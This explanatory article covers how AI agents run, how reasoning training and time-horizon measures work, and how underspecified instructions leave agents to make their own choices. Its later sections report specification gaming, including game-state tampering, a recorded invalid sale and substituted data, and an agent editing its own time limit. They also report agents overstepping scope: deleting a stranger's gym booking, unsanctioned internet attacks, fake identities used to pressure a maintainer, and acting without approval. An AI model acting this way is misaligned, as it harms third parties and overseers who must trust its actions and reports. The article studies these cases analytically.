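# Inference-time reasoning and AI autonomy: how agents act on new inputs after a human instruction

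## What an agent does after it receives an instruction

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a language model and acting on its output. After a person gives it an instruction, such as a request to fix some software, the agent searches, reads, edits files and runs commands until it finishes, asks for help or reaches a limit. This process is called a run. Programming is the most developed use of agents. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two widely used coding agents, and both companies have published accounts of how theirs work. Autonomy here means the extent to which an agent operates without human involvement, though there are several competing definitions.

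### Models, tokens and inference

An agent produces language with a large language model (LLM). *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM as a function that maps one sequence of tokens to another. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model produces its output one token at a time, based on the input and the output so far.

A model's output for a given input depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that a company adjusts during training. Inference is the use of the model after training, when someone supplies an input and the model computes an output. In ordinary English, an inference is a conclusion reached by reasoning, but here the word means only running a trained model. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with a single token has performed inference, but nobody would call that reasoning. Inference-time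 reasoning is a narrower term for the intermediate text that a model generates while in use, before or between its actions, to work out what to do.

Running a model doesn't change its parameters. The model can still pick up a pattern from examples in its input, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as learning without parameter training. Anything an agent discovers during a run, such as that a command fails on a particular machine, is likewise available to the model only as text in its next input.

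### Context, tool calls and the harness

The context is all the text the model receives at one step. It includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the product's developer writes. Codex's system prompt is several hundred lines long and covers details as small as which search command to prefer. Every model has a context window, a hard limit on how many tokens it can take in at once. Tirmazi and colleagues put this limit at 1,000,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

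The model retains nothing between calls. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) explains that a coding assistant assembles the context from scratch for each call and sends all of it: the system prompt, tool definitions, and the complete history of messages and results. This resending makes an agent's work look continuous to a person.

A model on its own only outputs text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a file-reading tool and the location of a file. Other software must then carry out the request. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), the generated text may contain reasoning and formatting, but a parser extracts the executable command, and only that command has any external effect.

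The harness is the software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the term for the layer around the model that provides tools and manages the context. Usage varies, however. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the software that runs the cycle the harness and the software that adds tools and memory the scaffold. "Harness" covers both here. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that agency belongs to the combination of model and harness, since a bare model cannot reach files, keep a record or try again. This is a thesis about how to describe these systems, which their review supports with arguments and design examples.

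### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the basic procedure of OpenAI's agent. The harness assembles the context and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the person or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the context and sends the context back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and then control returns to the person. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

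Developer documentation from Anthropic describes how an agent handles the instruction "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where tests are small programs that check whether other code works as it should. On the first pass, the model asks to run the tests, and three fail. On the second, it asks to read the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source file and reruns the tests, which all pass. On the fourth, it produces only a sentence reporting the fix, and the loop ends. The model decided during the loop to run the tests before reading any code and chose what edit to make, since the person had specified only a file and a goal.

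The harness ends the loop when the model's latest output contains no tool call. In ordinary runs, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. A closing message that reports success is therefore the model's own assessment, unless somebody has added a separate check. Developers can also impose cruder limits, such as a maximum number of passes or a maximum spend. A cap of two passes would have stopped the run above before the edit.

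Reid and colleagues describe the same cycle as planning, acting and observing. When they write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human produced them. Words such as "decide" and "compare" should be read the same way in any account of agents.

### The loop in notation

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, write the loop in a compact form, which needs only small changes here. Let s be the system prompt, q the person's instruction and π the trained model with its parameters fixed. The starting context is

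c(0) = (s, q)

At step t, which is one pass through the loop, the model generates reasoning r(t) and then an action a(t), and the environment returns an observation o(t):

r(t) ~ π( · | c(t) )

a(t) ~ π( · | c(t), r(t) )

c(t+1) = ( c(t), r(t), a(t), o(t) )

The sign "~" means the software samples the output. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software draws one, so two runs with the same start can diverge. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and results is called the run's trajectory.

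Because π stays the same throughout a run, any difference between what the model does at step 3 and at step 30 must come from the context or from random sampling. The instruction q doesn't change and is usually a tiny part of that context. Everything else that accumulates is either the model's own output or new input, which is anything that enters after the instruction, such as a tool result, a document, or a message from another agent.

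The reasoning term r(t) can also be empty, and the loop still runs. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, defines an action as one complete model output, which may contain reasoning, a tool request, a message to another agent or any combination of them. The report places the boundary of the environment at the model's output, which makes the harness part of the environment. Under that definition, o(t) includes the harness's interventions. For example, if a permission rule blocks a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result.

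The last line of the notation holds only while everything fits in the context window. Near the limit, the harness compacts the context by replacing the long history with something shorter, usually a summary. Claude Code's summary keeps the person's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and advises people to put lasting rules in a project file that the harness includes with every request. Zhu and colleagues' system lets the model trigger a reset itself. The next context consists of s, q and any notes the model has saved, so the reset keeps the exact wording of the instruction but loses any findings the model didn't save.

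Harnesses often store the full history, but summarising it afresh for every query would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that one such summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 with Claude Fable 5 and take about 26 minutes for the output alone. Agents therefore carry the shortened version forward, and each later compaction shortens the previous one's output. The same researchers put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and then asked which items had been in the list. The answers were little better than guesses. Recalling a long arbitrary list is a harsh test, so the result is weak evidence of how well a summary preserves the thread of an ordinary task, but it confirms that compaction can lose detail that no later step recovers.

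### An example: the failing tests

The following run is invented. A software team has an agent with access to its code, and the team's tests run automatically every night.

0. A person writes: "The nightly tests are failing. Find out why and fix it."
1. The agent reads a log, which shows that a software library the code relies on has changed.
2. Its reasoning compares three remedies: keeping the old version of the library, adapting the code to the new one, or skipping the test. It adapts the code.
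3. One test still fails, because the agent has no access to a database.
4. It finds a password in a file that would give it access.
5. It starts a second agent, a subagent, to update twelve other files that use the library.
6. It submits the change for review.

Each numbered step is coarser than a step in the notation and may take many passes through the loop. In the opening example, c(0) contains the developer's text and the person's two sentences, neither of which mentions a library. In r(0), the model might decide to start with the latest log. It then calls the file-reading tool, which is a(0), and receives the text of the log, which is o(0). From c(1) onwards, the context includes a line about the library that the person did not supply and may never have seen. The model can then make the comparison in step 2.

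The instruction is realistic. Anthropic's *Claude Code common developer use cases* lists fixing a failing test first, and its sample prompt also asks the agent to figure out why some tests are failing and fix them. In Anthropic's example, a person approves the agent's proposed edit before the tests run again, whereas in the invented run nobody looks at anything until step 6.

### Where people enter

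Several people usually shape a run before it starts. The company that trains the model determines π. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the competence of current agents to this training, particularly to rewarding the model for results that a program can verify. The product's developer writes the system prompt s.

Permissions and the available tools together determine what an agent can do without asking. Zhou and colleagues describe permissions at several levels, where a user sets personal preferences, a project specifies which files and commands are available, and an organisation imposes limits that no project can override. Permissions take two forms, text that influences the model and limits enforced on its commands. In Codex, text in the starting context describes which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask for approval. Separately, a sandbox, which is a restricted environment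 for running commands, limits what the commands can do regardless of what the model outputs. The Codex sandbox covers only the agent's own command-line tool, and tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

Codex puts the user's instruction at the end of a list that already holds the tool definitions, the permissions text, any project instructions and a description of the machine. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant, so the user's instruction ranks below the developer's rules.

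After c(0), people are involved only if they intervene or the agent stops to ask. A person using Claude Code can press a key to cancel the current action, or type a correction that the model reads once the running tool calls finish. They can also refuse a tool call without ending the run. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The permission mode determines how often the agent asks for approval. In one mode, it asks before every file edit and command. In another, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, an automatic classifier checks most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, so the agent asks far less often.

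### Chatbots, workflows and agents

If the person in the example had pasted the log into a chatbot that makes a single pass from context to text, the chatbot could have named the changed library and suggested a fix, perhaps after much reasoning. The person would then have made the edit, run the tests, seen that one still failed and decided what to do about it. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without the loop as an AI agent.

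Workflows are similar to agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) defines a workflow as a system that runs models and tools along code paths a programmer has fixed in advance, and an agent as a system in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. For example, a team could build a workflow for failing tests that fetches the log each morning, has one model summarise it and another draft a remedy, and sends the summary and draft to an engineer. Models would write all the content, but the steps would be the same every day. If the log pointed to a missing database permission, the workflow would still draft a remedy and send it on, because it has no branch for anything else. Workflows are more predictable than agents, and Anthropic recommends the simplest design that does the job, often a single well-prepared model call.

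The definitions don't separate workflows from agents cleanly. In one workflow Anthropic lists, a central model divides a task into parts and hands them to other models. The parts depend on the input, so the model makes some of the decisions about what happens next. Step 5 of the example, taken alone, looks just like this workflow, but here no programmer wrote a rule to divide the work at that point, or at all.

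## What reasoning at inference time adds

An agent can act without writing any reasoning first, but written reasoning helps because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it generates. If the model answers immediately, it can do very little computation first. If it writes out intermediate results, each one becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can do a long calculation in short steps.

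### From prompted chains to trained reasoning

In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that chain-of-thought prompting could get an ordinary model to write this kind of text, working step by step before it answers. The model could now plan, but it did all its reasoning before the answer and used only what was already in the prompt. Given the failing tests, it could have listed plausible causes but had no way to find out which was right.

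ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced the same year, alternates reasoning with tool calls. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) describe it as a loop of reasoning, acting and observing that allows repeated planning and error correction. If one test still fails after the agent has adapted the code to the new library, its next reasoning step can start from the new error message. But ReAct was mainly a prompting method, so its success depended on how well a model could keep up the pattern without having been trained to do so.

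OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, were trained differently, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems and the training software adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The reward can depend on the final answer alone. Earlier researchers had also tried rewarding individual steps, which takes a lot of human labour. For one 2023 paper, OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions.

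R1's training used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model generates a group of answers to one problem, a program gives each answer i a reward r(i), and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

A(i) = ( r(i) − mean of r ) / standard deviation of r

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. Nobody tells the model how to reason, but if attempts in which it rechecks a sum or abandons a dead end reach the correct answer more often, rechecking and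 backtracking become more common.

This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review).

Developers then built trained reasoning into the agent loop. In January 2025, DeepSeek let R1 search the web while it reasoned, and a week later OpenAI released Deep Research, a research agent based on its o3 model. Researchers also began to reward whole trajectories, including tool calls, so that models learned to alternate between reasoning and acting, as in ReAct, without being prompted to. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, gives a general algorithm with actions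 for reasoning, using a tool and reflecting on earlier steps. An agent with all three can drop its first explanation of a failing test when a later error contradicts it. However, the written reasoning may not reflect what causes the agent's action.

Trained reasoning also let developers adjust how much a model reasons. Inference-time scaling means spending more computation on a problem while the model is in use, either on a longer chain of reasoning or on several attempts in parallel. OpenAI reported in January 2025 that moving its o3-mini model from low to high reasoning effort typically raised accuracy by 10–30% on tests of mathematics, science and programming. On one mathematics competition, reasoning models cost between 10 and 74 times as much to run as other models. These tests all pose single questions, so a mistake affects only one answer, but a mistake in an agent's run can ruin every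 step after it.

### The arithmetic of long runs

If every step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, a run of n steps has no errors with probability p to the power n. At 99% per step, 100 steps all succeed 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the number of steps that a model can complete with overall success rate s:

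H(s) = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible run ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can appear to slow on tests made of short questions while the length of task a model can finish is growing quickly.

That formula assumes that any error is fatal. If the agent instead notices and repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave lasting damage, and a 100-step task succeeds 82% of the time. The task length with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to about 346. Reasoning could help both prevent and catch errors, although catching them usually also takes some new input, such as a failed test. The 82% figure is generous because it assumes that each repair is correct, comes before later steps build on the mistake, and is possible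 at all. For example, an agent that has emailed the wrong customer can notice the error but can't take the message back.

Real errors aren't independent, and this can raise or lower the chance that a run succeeds. If nine runs in ten were flawless and the tenth had a 10% error rate at every step, the average error rate would still be 1%, but 90% of 100-step runs would succeed. On the other hand, an agent that misreads the log at the start may make a dozen more mistakes as a result. Its checks are likely to miss them because the checks rely on the same misreading. The error rate can also climb as the run goes on.

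### Long execution with and without reasoning

Sinha and colleagues tested for such a climb with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. With no reasoning text, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15.

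Accuracy on individual turns also fell over time. To find out why, the researchers edited the models' histories. When they corrected every earlier answer, any decline that remained at turn 100 had to come from the length of the context. When they planted wrong answers instead, accuracy fell further with each increase in the number of errors. They call this tendency of errors in the context to make new errors more likely self-conditioning. Context length had little effect on the accuracy of very large models, but planted errors still reduced it. The researchers also report self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks, including WebShop, a simulated shopping task.

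Turning on reasoning removed the self-conditioning effect. The Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to seek correct answers rather than continue the pattern in their context. The setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped by making the models work on each new turn afresh. Removing old history also reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason, which suggests that a harness could provide some of the same benefit by trimming the context. But a coding agent can discard less of its history because it needs the findings recorded there.

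The same study measured how many additions a model could chain in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, a model with 670 billion parameters, could chain no more than six. R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, reached more than 100. Among the other reasoning models, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. The gap between V3 and R1 reflects R1's extra training as well as the text it writes, and addition is unusually easy to work through in writing. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning lets a model carry out a known procedure for longer, but little evidence on whether it helps an agent pick the right procedure, because the researchers supplied the plan.

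The improvement came with models trained through reinforcement learning to reason. Taking a majority vote over parallel attempts, another way to use more computation, brought only marginal gains. Prompting the non-reasoning models to verify their own answers or write out a chain of thought didn't fully eliminate self-conditioning.

Newer models also need written reasoning less. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) gave frontier models more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. They estimated how long a person would need to answer the questions that a model gets right half the time. This time was just over three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it had doubled roughly every year for six years across successive frontier models. They predicted that it could pass seven minutes by 2028.

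GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, has probably passed that mark. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon without written reasoning between eight minutes and an hour, most likely at 15 to 40 minutes, and notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, arrived at 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The range is wide because Astra comes close to the top score on the whole set of questions. The model evidently now does a good deal of multi-step work without writing it out. But the questions were standalone, so the results don't show that a model could manage hours of tool use without writing anything down.

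### Reasoning and invented tools

Yin and colleagues tested whether reasoning has a drawback. They wrote requests that a model could fulfil only with one particular tool, such as asking for the current time in a named town, and then withheld the tool. The model had no tools in one condition and an irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both conditions, the correct response was to admit that the request was impossible. Each condition had 296 requests. The table gives the share of responses in which a model invented a tool or misused the one it had, as judged by another language model.

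| Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to reason and then call tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The two trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B had the same data, rewards and settings and differed only in whether they had to reason first. Yin and colleagues infer that the rise in invented tools is associated with the reasoning step more than with reinforcement learning in general. But the version that reasoned also learned its training task much better, with a final reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so the difference may instead reflect how far it moved from the original model. Training on school mathematics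 problems, with no tools in the data, also raised the rates of invented tools.

The Qwen3 results are more direct evidence about inference-time reasoning, because switching it on doesn't change the model's parameters. The effect is smaller and uneven. With no tools available, reasoning added about 4 bad responses out of 296 for the 8B model and about 11 for the 32B model. The only large increase, about 61, occurred when the 8B model had an irrelevant tool. Most of the study's alarming results therefore concern training models to reason, much more than having an existing model reason for longer.

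Instructing the model not to use tools that weren't provided lowered the highest rate of invented tool use, measured when no tools were available, only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered that rate to 55.8%, but also reduced the reward on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

The benchmark has a single step and uses fairly small models. In a full agent, the harness would return an error message if the model called a non-existent tool, and the model could try something else. But if the model writes an invented result straight into its reply, the harness has no call to reject. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites the finding as one reason why agents will be harder for people to supervise, because an invented tool result can look plausible and its consequences can spread through the later steps of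 a plan.

### METR's time horizon

Most real tasks don't come with a known number of steps. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures their length by how long they take people. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), presents this as a common scale for comparing very different models, since individual benchmarks go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists the three sets of tasks involved: one of software engineering problems, one of machine-learning research engineering and one of short computer tasks. METR has skilled people do the tasks, runs each model on them and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

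P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^β )

Here t is the time a person needs, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The horizon is measured in human working time, not the model's running time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may take far less than 12 hours to finish a task that takes a person 12 hours, and a harness can keep a weak model running for days.

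Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's time horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The tenfold gain from GPT-4 to o1 took 21 months, or about six months per doubling. That is close to the seven-month trend in METR's original paper, so the gain may not be due to reasoning. Between o1 and GPT-5 the doubling time was under four months. This is consistent with reasoning training having sped up progress, though the models, tools and harnesses all changed at once.

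Zhao and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether an agent's gains come from its framework or its model. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks much of the recent advance comes from code interpreters, verification and harnesses. METR didn't design its time horizons to isolate any one component, so they can't be used to determine how much each one contributes.

The newest values are also imprecise. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours in spring 2026, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. A test needs problems that the model fails as well as ones it solves, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already acknowledged that the latest models failed few of its tasks. Enlarging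 the task suite in that version alone raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the new version also cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

An even chance of success is a low bar for unsupervised work. Marcus objects that this standard does not address reliability at all, and the 80% figures support him. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5's horizon on the older task suite dropped from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 minutes when the required success rate rose to 80%. If errors occurred at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be only about three times as long as the 80% one, but it is nearly eleven times as long, probably because tasks that take people the same amount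 of time vary a great deal in difficulty for the model. Extending the same curve to 95% success gives a horizon of about two minutes, though this extrapolation is very rough.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites differences that METR itself lists, including that software scores every task automatically, no other agents are involved, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. He also thinks the human times come from too few people, and that those people are too closely connected to METR.

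OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of its real research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

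Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from the OpenAI data that agents there reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and puts the figure at Google at about nine minutes. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was four hours. Some of that gap comes from differences in measuring time, since METR's durations are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the field might need as little as a tenth as long. Even a tenfold correction would leave METR's figure at 24 minutes, still above both companies' figures, though the models and tasks differ. OpenAI's data still show the same direction of change as METR's, with success rates at least doubling in seven months.

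METR has since revised its tests, publishing the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

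## What the instruction leaves for the agent to decide

In the failing-tests example, a person wrote, "The nightly tests are failing. Find out why and fix it." An agent could satisfy those words by repairing the code, going back to the old version of the library or, on a literal reading, deleting the tests. An instruction is underspecified when more than one course of action satisfies its words, so the agent has to choose. Almost every instruction is underspecified, including those people give each other. This is usually harmless because the person would accept any of the likely choices.

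An agent that doesn't satisfy the words of an instruction has failed in the ordinary way, as when it is told to make the tests pass and they still fail. In the harmful cases, the agent satisfies the words in a way that the person would reject if they could see everything it did. Researchers call this specification gaming. Adding detail to an instruction leaves fewer ways to satisfy it, which helps only if the detail rules out some that the person would reject.

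### Means, subgoals, limits and finishing

At step 2 of the example, the agent compares three remedies and chooses how to carry out the instruction. Keeping the old library is quick but puts off the problem. Adapting the code takes longer and changes files the team may not expect it to change. Skipping the test turns the nightly report green but leaves the fault in place. The person didn't specify a remedy and may not learn there was a choice until the review at step 6.

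Subgoals are aims that the agent takes up because they serve the one it already has. By step 4, getting into the database has become a subgoal, although the instruction doesn't mention a database. The agent sets out to fix the tests, so it tries to make the last test pass, so it tries to reach the database, so it looks for a password. Each subgoal looks reasonable given the one before it, but the last can be far from anything the person had in mind.

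The person also set no limits on what the agent may do while doing the task. A new employee who found the password would probably ask before using it. People leave such limits unsaid because they expect each other to know them.

The person also didn't say what counts as finished. The agent could stop when every test passes, or when all but one pass and it has honestly reported that the last one needs database access. This choice affects how far the agent is likely to push the unstated limits, because it has a reason to use the password only if every test must pass.

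### The goal-plan-execution gap

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a person asks an agent to do and what it does. The gap can open when the model turns the goal into a plan, and again when the agent carries out the plan with its tools. Passi and Singh also distinguish delegating an action, where the person has already decided on the procedure, from delegating discretion, where the person gives the agent a goal and lets it judge which procedure to follow.

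The main example comes from a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. Researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light switched on and off, and they asked an agent to compare the flies' speed in the two conditions. The laboratory normally computes an average for each fly and then averages across the group. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent all the others. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's true average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the substitution only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

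Another case involves the AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI built to automate research. Its testers set an explicit limit on how long an experiment could run, but the system could try to change that limit. When experiments exceeded it, the system tried to edit the code to extend the time instead of making the experiments faster.

Passi and Singh present cases from fieldwork and from other people's research, but they do not estimate how often the gap causes problems. The term also covers failures with quite different causes, from a misread goal to a badly handled tool, so it is more useful for locating a problem than for explaining it.

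### What a person asks for, permits and causes

When an agent does something surprising, people often argue about whether its user told it to. The argument is easier to settle if they distinguish what the user asked for, what the user permitted, and what the user merely caused. Users ask for the result or action that their words describe. They permit an action if they have allowed it, expressly or by common understanding, and had the authority to allow it. They merely cause everything else that happens because they gave the instruction.

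Authorised scope is what the people entitled to decide on the task have permitted the agent to do. It differs from latitude, which is what the agent's permissions and tools let it do without asking. Access that someone forgot to restrict adds to latitude but not to authorised scope.

At step 4 of the example, the agent can read the file that holds the password, so using the password lies within its latitude. The person's request for working tests causes the database login, but they didn't ask for it, and whether they permitted it depends on facts outside the instruction. If the team keeps the password in that file for the tests to use, the agent is within its authorised scope. If an engineer left a personal password there by mistake, the agent is outside that scope, and the person who wrote the instruction may have no authority to approve the login even if the agent asks.

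In a real case from Australia, a user asked an agent to book a popular gym class. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* dates the case to 30 April 2026 and identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, which the user was running in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. The agent reported that it had found a way to book him in months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed, because the booking software didn't enforce the limits shown on the website. He was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and when he asked whether he could move up, the agent removed the person at the head of the list.

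The agent presented the removal as a test of the software's security. It wrote that the system had no checks on cancelling other people's reservations and that the user had "moved from #4 to #3 already", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. When the user told it to undo the change, it said it couldn't and apologised.

The user had asked the agent for a gym class and then asked it a question, which it could have answered with "yes, because the software has a flaw." He hadn't authorised it to remove another member's reservation, and he couldn't have, because the place belonged to that member and the gym set the rules. But he did cause the removal, and Australian criminal law has trouble with cases where someone causes an act without authorising it. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*,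 the three offences that might apply all require proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorised, and the user knew only that he had asked about a gym class. No one has reported any charges.

The early bookings are less clear-cut. He had asked for a class, and the software accepted the dates. A person who found the same loophole might have thought that using it was fair or that it was cheating. An underspecified instruction often leaves the agent to decide questions that people disagree about.

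### Evidence that agents exceed their instructions

An early study, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko et al., 2025), found that models told to win at chess against a strong program sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing it. Malmqvist's *Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes a similar test using tic-tac-toe against a program that plays perfectly, where honest play can't do better than a draw. The most common trick was to edit the file that recorded the board. When the prompt stressed not losing, models often left the game, which followed the wording of the prompt but wasn't what anyone wanted.

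Each of these studies used a single toy game. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a model acting as a salesperson could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and a simple program would check only that each summary existed and had the right format. Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least.

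They also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four showed more specification gaming after training, with rates rising by 32% to 170%. Letting a trained model reason more had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and the two Claude models gamed at or near their highest rates with reasoning switched off. The models date from 2025, and the researchers concede that some of their tasks may have left the correct behaviour unclear.

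The consequences were more serious in a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described in its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026. Agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

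Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. By subtraction, Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%). These rates are uncertain because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and some agents picked up instructions that another agent had left in public.

The conditions were unusual too. AISI had opened internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In a number of runs it had also misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its scope. But in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

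According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI meant the agents to attack nothing outside the simulation, but it acknowledges that it never told them to leave the open internet alone or to avoid deceiving people. The agents had to decide for themselves how to treat anything on neither list.

Independent evaluators saw similar conduct in GPT-6 Astra, this time in simulation. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, draws on OpenAI's account of those evaluations. Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on the people who maintain open-source software. Sometimes it asked for permission, received no approval and went ahead anyway.

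OpenAI reports more favourable results, finding Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised scope, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Both findings could be true, since Astra could keep to its limits more often than Sol and still break them in some settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as a large step up in cyber capability, so its remaining lapses could also do more damage. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

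### Writing more detailed instructions

The obvious remedy is to state the limits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this by telling each model not to use the exploit they were measuring. Gaming fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding settings. The researchers point out that they knew exactly which exploit to forbid, so their results overstate how well the remedy works.

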